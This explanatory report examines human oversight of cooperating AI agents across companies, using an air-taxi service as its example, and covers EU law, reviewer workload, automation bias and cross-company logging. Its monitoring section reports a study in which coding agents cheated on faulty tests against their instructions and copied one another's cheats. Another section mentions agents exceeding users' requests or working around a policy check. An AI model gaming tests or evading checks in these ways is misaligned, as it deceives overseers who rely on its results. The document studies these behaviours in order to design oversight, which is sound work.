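Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas to have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. The supervisor does not steer but can switch the vehicle off at any time. When a vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a safe state. It must also bring itself to a safe state if it loses its radio connection. Germany has separately allowed remote driving, in which a person steers from a distance, on a trial basis since December 2025.

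| | EU drone traffic services | German driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision from a distance | Authorising a flight before take-off | Approving an exceptional manoeuvre |
| Must a person make it? | No, software can process requests | Yes |
| Who avoids an immediate collision | The drone's operator | The vehicle |
| If the two levels disagree | The provider can withdraw an authorisation, but does not fly the drone | The vehicle must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre |
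| Several companies | Providers must exchange safety information | The rules centre on one vehicle, its owner and its supervisor |

The German rules state in law when the vehicle overrides the person, a question left open at Überlingen in 2002. A stationary car can also wait for an answer, which makes approval far more practical on a road than in the air. The drone rules are closer to the air-taxi trip because they provide for competing companies sharing one airspace. But neither set of rules gives a role to a coordinator that belongs to a separate trip company. If the coordinator's plan conflicts with a drone authorisation or a supervisor's refusal, the plan has to give way, and the trip company's contracts should state this.

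### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act addresses oversight through the design of individual systems rather than the interactions between them. Its two main articles on oversight cover only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, through measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

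- understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The article does not require a person to approve each action, but two people must separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. A coordinator that works within rules set by people could therefore comply if its overseers can, in practice, follow what it does and stop it. A controller who has an override button but only ten seconds to assess a diversion could hardly oversee the coordinator effectively.

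The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk as defined in Article 79 of the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The deployer may decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

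Both articles refer to "the deployer" and "the system" in the singular. If the trip company deploys the coordinator and the air-taxi operator deploys an AI dispatch program, each company must appoint competent overseers for its own system. Neither article determines whose overseer prevails when they disagree. The authority that Article 26 requires is also limited to what the deployer itself holds, so the trip company can't give its controller the right to land another company's aircraft.

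Article 26 also does not require deployers to warn one another. A trip company that suspends its coordinator because of a suspected fault must tell the provider and the authority, but it need not tell the fleets still carrying out the coordinator's last instructions. The requirement for a safe state has a similar gap, because a coordinator that stops sending messages may itself be in a safe state while six aircraft wait for their next instruction.

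Scholars disagree about how serious such gaps are. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to operate largely without people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that many duties already exist but are fragmented and need to work across supply chains. This second view fits Article 14 fairly well, since a provider can be asked to design a coordinator that others can stop safely. It fits less well where no duty exists, as with warnings between deployers.

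Technical standards may fill in some details. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that any standard for Article 14 will have to deal with the oversight gap that arises when a system carries out many steps by itself. In early 2026, the relevant standard was still a confidential draft, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* finds it unclear who should be responsible for overseeing agents in advance, but argues that providers would have to design for this oversight if reacting alone is not effective. Until this is settled, the companies need a contract that ranks their overseers, requires each company to tell the others about any suspension, and defines a safe state for the whole trip.

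### Monitoring the federation

Someone who can see a danger between organisations also needs a working connection to the people involved and the authority to intervene. More than two minutes before the Überlingen collision, a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an automatic warning that the two aircraft were in conflict. The controller tried to phone Zurich, but the main telephone system was off for maintenance and the backup had a fault. The controller could have broadcast a general warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required controllers to coordinate with the responsible colleague before acting outside their own area.

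In a federation of agents, there may be no such person. Reid and colleagues describe a population-scale monitoring gap, in which each company sees its own agents fully but can't see the pattern they form with other companies' agents. They propose shared monitoring that combines data from all participants. Companies will hesitate to share commercial secrets, but they may not have to. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Similarly, a monitor of air taxis would need each aircraft's destination and arrival time, but not the passenger's name or fare.

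The best evidence that such monitoring is needed comes from software agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. The only way to pass that test was to write code that tricked it, which the instructions forbade. Agents could instead report the fault.

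In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents worked in teams and could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models were the same in both cases, so tests of single agents would have missed most of the problem.

Cheats spread even after they were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing the cheat in the shared record, almost always with a label marking it as rejected. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a trick that works. Warnings from honest agents were more effective when they came early. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still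 cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. With a single planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Some 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and all the agents in the large networks used the same model. When those networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But agents sometimes cheated without a planted example. In one experiment, a third of them cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a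 sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

The study does not show that air-taxi coordinators would behave this way, but they plausibly could. Suppose several companies' coordinators learn from a shared record of accepted plans, and one gets a plan approved by listing a full vertiport as an available alternative. The others may copy the trick, even though each passed its own safety tests. The monitor should therefore look for the same unusual step at several companies, and the companies should keep rejected plans out of the records their agents read. Incident reports can go to people instead.

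A monitor also needs a way to delay agreements. Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods, which leave time between an agreement and the moment it takes effect. Before the period begins, both companies' agents issue structured statements of the terms, so that the people responsible can compare the statements and cancel the agreement if they differ. A five-minute period would suit the trip company's reservation of landing pads for the evening. It would give a monitor time to notice that three companies had reserved the same pads, and it would not delay passengers, but it would be useless for an aircraft that needs a pad immediately.

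For faster problems, the federation can use circuit breakers, automatic rules that restrict activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Reid and colleagues compare them to stock market circuit breakers and cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when algorithmic trading contributed to a fall that briefly erased about \$1 trillion from the value of American shares. They suggest first limiting how often agents can act, then slowing them further, and finally pausing the whole system.

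Pausing the whole system works for a market but not for aircraft in the air. The air-taxi federation might instead shut down in stages, stopping new bookings when reserved and expected arrivals would fill 80% of the pads, and stopping take-offs at 90%. Aircraft already in flight would keep their permission to land, and their onboard software would keep controlling the approach.

Reid and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for limits on shared resources secret, because agents that know a threshold can learn to stay just below it. Secrecy makes sense for a market, but in aviation it conflicts with the lesson of Überlingen, where people died because those involved did not share an understanding of which system took priority. A reasonable compromise is to keep the exact threshold out of the agents' data but tell every control room what each stage does, who can trigger it by hand and who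 can end it. The person who ends a pause should belong to the federation, not to a company that loses money during the pause.

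## Checking that human reviewers can keep up

Authority to approve or stop an action achieves little if requests arrive faster than a person can read them. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can exist unnoticed long before anything fails. A company can check for it by calculating whether its reviewers have enough time and then testing whether they notice errors.

### How many reviewers a service needs

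Suppose the trip company runs 400 trips an hour and its software flags 5% of them, or 20 trips, for review. If a review takes three minutes on average, those 20 reviews will occupy one person for the full hour.

One reviewer is still too few, because requests arrive unevenly. The reviewer can't work ahead in a quiet spell and has no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy one, so the queue grows without limit over time.

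The standard M/M/2 queueing model gives the waiting times for two reviewers. It assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that the reviewers take requests in order and do no other work, and that every request waits until it is reviewed.

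Requests arrive at a rate of 1/3 per minute, and each busy reviewer completes 1/3 of a review per minute. Let $p_n$ be the proportion of time during which $n$ requests are waiting or under review. In the long run, the number of requests must rise from $n$ to $n+1$ as often as it falls back. With one request present, one reviewer is working, so $p_1 = p_0$. With two or more, both are working and requests leave twice as fast, so each further proportion is half the one before it:

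$$p_0\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) = 3p_0 = 1$$

Both reviewers are therefore idle a third of the time, only one is busy another third, and both are busy the remaining third, so a new request has a one in three chance of waiting.

While both are busy, they complete 2/3 of a review per minute and 1/3 of a request arrives, a net gain of 1/3 per minute. In this model, the requests that have to wait do so for three minutes on average, so the mean over all requests is one minute. The probability of waiting longer than $t$ minutes is

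$$P(W > t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-t/3}$$

Although the mean wait is only one minute, about 17% of flagged decisions wait longer than two minutes. If the fallback starts after two minutes, those decisions are made before any person has looked at them.

The figure is worse if the two minutes must also cover the review itself. Under the same assumptions, 63% of reviews would be unfinished when the fallback starts. Hiring more reviewers would hardly help, because 51% of reviews take longer than two minutes even when they begin immediately. The company would need to give reviewers more time or a simpler decision.

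A storm that doubles the number of flags to 40 an hour fully loads both reviewers, and the queue again grows without limit.

| Requests per hour | Reviewers | Mean wait | Requests that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |
| 20 | 2 | 60 seconds | 17% |
| 20 | 3 | 8 seconds | 2% |
| 40 | 2 | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |
| 40 | 3 | 80 seconds | 23% |
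| 40 | 4 | 16 seconds | 5% |

Even these figures are probably too optimistic for a storm, because closing one landing site can cause several trips to be flagged at once. If six requests arrive together and each takes exactly three minutes to review, two reviewers start the last pair after six minutes, and four of the six requests wait longer than two minutes.

Review by a second company adds delay. If the air-taxi operator must also approve each diversion and has an identical but independent queue, at least one of the two reviews starts late in about 31% of cases. The queues would not be independent in a storm, because both companies would be busy at once.

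The dashboard may not show any of this. The model assumes that requests wait indefinitely, but the fallback removes them after two minutes, so the queue always looks short. If 60 requests an hour reach two reviewers who can together complete 40, at least a third must end in the fallback. The number of fallbacks is therefore a better warning sign than the length of the queue.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. An air-taxi service has to stop take-offs before the overload begins, when a forecast suggests more diversions than its reviewers can handle.

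### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers who study people supervising several robots approach the same problem from the robot's side. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time ($IT$) is how long a person then needs to deal with it. Fan-out ($FO$) is the number of robots one person can handle:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

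While the person attends to one robot, the others use up their neglect time. The "+1" counts the robot that is getting attention.

If 400 trips start each hour and last half an hour on average, 200 are under way at any moment. Together they produce 20 requests an hour, or about one for every ten hours of travel. With a neglect time of 600 minutes and an interaction time of three minutes, the fan-out is 201.

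That is almost exactly the load at which a single reviewer's queue grows without limit. The formula assumes that requests come one after another with perfect timing, so fan-out is the most vehicles a person could handle and a poor guide to staffing. Later versions add waiting time to the denominator, including the time a person needs to notice a problem and work out what is happening. One extra minute of waiting reduces the fan-out here to 151. A storm that doubles the flags halves the neglect time, so a ratio of vehicles to supervisors that is safe in clear weather may become unsafe within an hour.

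The choice of AI system also affects staffing, because systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's. At 400 trips an hour and three minutes per review, the first system would occupy nearly eight full-time reviewers and the second nearly six. Such differences probably arise because some systems are better at indicating which of their answers are doubtful. A buyer should therefore ask how much review a system needs as well as how accurate it is.

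### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have enough time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The figures don't transfer directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

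Training reviewers in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All the physicians had training in AI and were free to ignore its advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those given wrong advice on three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those given only correct advice.

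A controller who approves an agent's action has a slightly different task, and the most detailed data on it come from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. A high rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, because most commands are safe, and the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

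To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous permission request replaced an ordinary one on the screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

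Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so part of the decline may reflect differences between people who went through many requests and people who went through few. But even early in a session, testers caught only 17% of the dangerous requests, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

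A smaller independent experiment had better results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these unrequested actions but completed 94% of the actions that the task required, so they told the two kinds apart fairly well. Yan described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount, which probably made it easier to judge than a line of code.

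Another group in the experiment first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, although the experiment can't show this. The design seems worse than approving every action, but participants in all three groups reported high levels of control.

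Many people also say they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 about these requests. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

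The wording of a request may matter as much as the reader's attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. "Approve new route?" would be just as uninformative to a controller who can't see when each company last checked that the vertiport was open.

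Most of this evidence is about code, medical images or simulated errands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight often relies on artificial tasks and indirect measures. These figures don't predict how often an air-taxi controller would miss a closed vertiport, so the company has to measure that itself.

### Four ways to test reviewers

The most direct method is a seeded-error test, in which the company puts a plan it knows to be wrong among the real requests and records whether the reviewer rejects it. Reid and colleagues recommend this, along with replays of near misses. They suggest having reviewers first work out the right answer to a replay with plenty of time, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The trip company might insert a diversion to a closed vertiport once an hour and block any seeded plan from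 reaching an aircraft.

A few successes are weak evidence that reviewers catch most errors. If they catch 20 seeded errors out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that it is below 5%, the company needs 59 successes in a row. It should also count how many good plans reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. The test covers only errors that somebody thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds or perform worse in a storm than on a quiet morning.

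The override rate is the share of requests that reviewers reject or change. It is easy to collect but ambiguous. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and each rejects 30. Both have an override rate of 3%, but the first catches 18 of the dangerous requests and the second catches one. A fall in the rate could mean that the coordinator has improved or that its reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

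Dwell time, the time a request stays open before the reviewer decides, can show that a decision was made too quickly for a proper review, such as a comparison of three landing sites in two seconds. Less extreme times are harder to interpret, because a reviewer may be fast from experience or slow because of a phone call. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies that a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

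Dwell time also connects review quality with capacity. The queueing model treats the three-minute review as fixed, but reviewers hurry under pressure. If two reviewers cut each review to 90 seconds during a storm of requests, they can handle 40 requests an hour with a mean wait of 30 seconds. The queue looks better than on a normal day, although each decision gets half the review time. A company that rewards short queues may encourage this, so it should run seeded tests during its busiest hours and look at the results alongside waiting times.

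In a reconstruction test, reviewers receive a completed case and explain what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how accurate the account is, how long it takes, which handoffs between agents it misses and how confident the reviewer is. This test can reveal problems that asking reviewers to reject a single bad plan would not, such as a controller who doesn't know that the air-taxi operator keeps its own vertiport list. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. But reconstructing a case afterwards, without time pressure, is easier than understanding it during a flight. A reviewer who already knows about the injury will also find the warning signs more obvious.

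Reviewers' activity and confidence are poor substitutes for any of these tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied greatly. So asking controllers whether they feel in control would reveal little about their actual control.

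### People who answer for decisions they did not make

A reviewer who can't keep up may still have to answer for the result. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each. All had used a decision-support system for at least three months. The six healthcare workers made the final decisions, with the AI assisting. In finance, software approved or refused loans, and the five workers explained the outcome to customers. For the other five, who were in management roles or under automated scheduling, the AI's output had become the expected course of action.

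The finance workers had the least authority relative to what they had to explain. One described being "the person sitting in front of the customer" after the system had made the decision. Some knew of circumstances that the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy after a medical emergency, but could do little to record them or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker remains answerable for an outcome after authority over it has moved to the AI.

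The management cases may be closer to a controller's position. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". If a company makes controllers write a report when they reject a plan but not when they approve one, it makes approval the easier choice. Asking for a short reason either way, at least for a sample of requests, would reduce the imbalance.

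The study is small, and the type of AI role overlaps with the type of work, so it can't show which of the two caused the difference. It also relies only on workers' accounts, and most of the systems were older kinds of decision software rather than LLM agents. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post, offers some support. It describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology in which workers also had to defend AI decisions they had not made. When those workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, their duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

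Experts broadly agree that an agent can't itself be responsible. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 respondents agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would treat agents as autonomous only where the stakes are lower.

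The panel's results are the opinions of 29 invited people, and agreeing that software can't be responsible doesn't settle which person should be. The accompanying article recommends naming an accountable human for every decision and also governing the whole system, including developers and the companies that deploy it. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier, because a company can just put a name on a form. The easiest person to name is often the one who clicked "approve".

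### Making the reviewer's job possible

It is therefore plausible to object that a reviewer in name only mainly absorbs blame, as a "moral crumple zone". The experiments only partly support the usual reply that authority, time and training can make the review real.

Training and formal authority seem to help least on their own. The Pakistani physicians had both, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. More time would help a controller with an overloaded queue, but many of Anthropic's testers missed an obvious danger early in the session, when they had seen few requests. The way a request is presented and the type of decision seem to matter more. Users who approved nearly every command often rejected plans, and Yan's participants blocked most of the excessive actions when a plain sentence described each one. Commands and plans aren't exactly comparable, though, because someone may reject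 a plan over taste rather than safety.

This suggests giving reviewers fewer, larger decisions, such as approving the list of landing sites before take-off, and leaving routine checks to software. Reid and colleagues also advise reserving some decisions for people to make by themselves, so that they keep using their skills. In some cases, for example, the coordinator might hide its proposal until the controller has chosen a site.

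None of this makes a particular reviewer effective, so the company that relies on the review should have to show that it works. It should be able to produce the results of seeded tests under storm conditions, the share of requests that ended in the fallback, and examples of controllers who rejected a plan without suffering for it. If the trip company finds that its controllers catch only one closed vertiport in five during a storm, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, and the operations manager who relied on that approval to keep the service running should answer for the next bad diversion.

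## Keeping records that can be joined across companies

The operations manager can answer for a bad diversion only if somebody can establish what happened. In the air-taxi accident, the trip company's log shows that the fallback started, and the air-taxi operator's log shows where the aircraft landed. Neither log alone is enough to establish why it landed at a closed vertiport. When investigators can't join such records across companies, Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. The companies can prevent it only by agreeing before the accident on what to record and how to label it.

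### What an entry must contain

In SARC, the design with a gate that checks each action before it runs, Besanson requires every log entry to carry an attribution tuple, a fixed list of six items:

$$\alpha = \langle \mathbf{P}, \text{planner}, \text{executor}, \text{tool}, \text{auth}, C_{\text{eval}} \rangle$$

The table shows it filled in for the moment the fallback requests the diversion, in the version of the story where the trip company's instruction named the closed vertiport.

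| Item | Meaning | Entry for the diversion request |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{P}$ | Chain from the original principal to the acting agent | Trip company, coordinator copy 17 |
| planner | Agent that selected the action | Fallback rule, version 3 |
| executor | Agent that called the tool | Coordinator copy 17 |
| tool | Tool called | Air-taxi operator's diversion-request service |
| auth | Authority shared by everyone in the chain at that moment | May request a diversion of flight 12 to an open vertiport until 16:00 |
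| $C_{\text{eval}}$ | Rules checked, with results | Credential valid: yes. Approval overdue: yes. Vertiport 7 open: yes |

The planner entry prevents a likely misunderstanding by showing that a fixed rule chose this plan, not the coordinator's LLM, which had proposed a different one. The last row is the most useful to an investigator because it shows that the trip company's software did check the vertiport and got the wrong answer.

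To show why, the entry also needs the time when the trip company last updated its list. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, if the companies forbid the use of a vertiport list more than ten minutes old, a log without update times can never show a breach.

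The next entry is harder to record because the air-taxi operator's dispatch program now orders the aircraft to turn. Besanson defines the authority in the tuple as the authority that everyone in the chain shares, and the trip company has no authority to move an aircraft. If the chain continued from the trip company, there would be no shared authority and SARC would abort the diversion. The air-taxi operator should therefore start a new chain with itself as the original principal and cite the request that prompted the order. An investigator can then trace the events back to the trip company without the record implying that it had authority over the aircraft.

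Besanson wants these entries arranged as a tree, with each agent's records attached to the entry that delegated the work to it. Nobody should summarise the records as they pass up the tree. A summary such as "The coordinator diverted flight 12" is true but omits the fallback rule, the dispatch program and the checks each of them made.

The tuple also omits how an agent interpreted a message. Reid and colleagues recommend interpretation logging, which records what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received. If the trip company asks for an "available" site, the dispatch program's entry might show that it interpreted this as "no aircraft on the pad". Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", such an entry doesn't prove what drove the action, but an entry written before the landing is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards.

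The log should also record failed and abandoned attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets human approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the policy or worked around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends recording rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced a decision. For the diversion, the log would include the plan that nobody approved, when it appeared on the dashboard and when the controller opened it.

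### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of whether a log can identify those responsible. For each action $s$ in the set $S$ of actions that matter, let $\rho(s)$ be the true chain, listed from the agent that carried out the action back to the original principal. Let $\hat{\rho}(s)$ be the longest unbroken part of it, starting from the executing agent, that an auditor can recover. Attribution completeness (AC) is the fraction of actions with a fully recovered chain, and attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average length recovered:

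$$AC = \frac{|\{s \in S : |\hat{\rho}(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}|}{|S|}, \qquad ACD = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} |\hat{\rho}(s)|$$

Suppose the air-taxi operator's log is missing after the accident, and each company's log identifies only its own agents and the company itself.

| Action | True chain | True length | Length recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the scooter | Scooter lock, coordinator, trip company | 3 | 3 |
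| Request the diversion | Coordinator, trip company | 2 | 2 |
| Order the diversion | Dispatch program, coordinator, trip company | 3 | 0 |
| Land | Landing software, dispatch program, coordinator, trip company | 4 | 0 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 2/4 = 0.5. Chain depth is (3 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.25, compared with 3 for a complete log.

The zeros in the last two rows are a little harsh, because the trip company's log still contains its coordinator's request for a diversion. The request isn't counted because the recovered chain has to start with the executing agent. Losing the trip company's log instead would be worse, giving a completeness of 0 and a depth of 1, since every chain leads back to that company. This supports the Singapore Consensus's view that whoever operates the orchestration layer, here the trip company, should keep the records coherent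 across organisations.

Both measures give every action the same weight. A service with 99 traceable scooter rides and one untraceable landing would have a completeness of 0.99, so the companies should calculate the figures separately for dangerous actions. They also need to know the true chains, which in practice means using test trips. One good test is to remove one company's log and see what the other companies can still reconstruct.

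### Making the logs fit together

Messages are easier to compare when agents use structured handoffs, in which one agent passes work to another as a form with fixed fields instead of free text. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong city. With a form, those two fields would be empty, and the booking agent would request the missing details.

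A diversion request could have fields for the flight, the proposed site, the site's status, the source and time of that status, and when the request expires. An empty field should stop a routine booking but not an emergency landing. In an emergency, the dispatch program could fill the gap from its own data and record that it had done so. The companies would still have to agree on what each field means.

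The logs then need shared identifiers. A trip identifier lets an investigator collect all the entries for that trip, and message identifiers let each entry include the identifier of the message that caused it. The investigator can use these links to combine the separate logs into a single tree. These identifiers supplement the stable identity that each agent needs to obtain its credentials.

The companies should synchronise their clocks to a common source and record the likely error, because clock differences can make events appear in the wrong order. At Überlingen, seven seconds separated the controller's order to descend from the opposite instruction by TCAS, and two logs whose clocks differed by ten seconds could have reversed the sequence. Even if each company keeps its clock accurate to within two seconds, timestamps alone can't establish the order of events less than four seconds apart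 in different logs. Message links also help establish the order, because a reply that cites a request must have come after it.

### Signatures and tamper-evident logs

A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to edit its log. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, the log uses hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if the underlying data changes at all. Each entry $r_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

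$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Changing one old entry makes every later hash wrong. At level 3, the company also signs the entries with a private key, so outsiders can check them without trusting its systems.

A company that holds the log and the signing key can rewrite an entry, recompute the later hashes and sign them again. The other companies would catch this if they had already received one of the original later hashes. Exchanging hashes once a minute would limit undetected rewriting to about the last minute of entries, although that minute might include the accident.

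Who writes the entry matters as much as how the company protects it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues against trusting an agent's own record of its actions, because the code that misbehaves also writes the record. In its design, the service that receives a request signs a receipt instead. The agent's owner can later collect the receipts, check the signatures and decrypt the contents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also places the log with the receiving organisation, which signs an entry for each action it allows.

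If the dispatch program in the invented log had returned a signed receipt recording that it had ordered the diversion, the trip company could identify the executing agent even without the air-taxi operator's log. Attribution completeness would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and chain depth from 1.25 to 2, but the landing would remain untraceable.

The company receiving a request isn't always a neutral witness, because it may be at fault too. The trip company should therefore sign its request to the air-taxi operator, the operator should sign the receipt, and each company should keep both.

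Reid and colleagues point out that a signed record proves only that the signer committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. If the dispatch program signs "vertiport 7 open", the vertiport may still be closed. A thief with the key can sign anything. Signatures also can't reveal events that nobody recorded, though numbering the messages exposes some gaps. Signing a log after the accident protects it only from later changes, and someone may already have altered it.

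The added delay is a weak reason to go without these protections. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks and records tool calls before they run, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call while producing signed, hash-chained records. An LLM typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Several of the same researchers built Aegis. It records the immediate executor reliably but is less reliable for the rest of the delegation chain, which matters most between companies.

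### Trade secrets and personal data

A log detailed enough to explain an accident may also reveal the trip company's prompts, the air-taxi operator's prices and a passenger's movements. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

The shared log can easily avoid part of this by identifying the passenger with a trip number that only the trip company can connect to a name. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* goes further and stores the details of each request only as a hash, so readers can see that an action took place without seeing its contents. But a plain hash is weak protection for simple facts. In a city with 30 vertiports, anyone can hash all 30 names and find the one that matches. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this, but somebody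 must then keep both the number and the original entry, or the log will be useless to an investigator.

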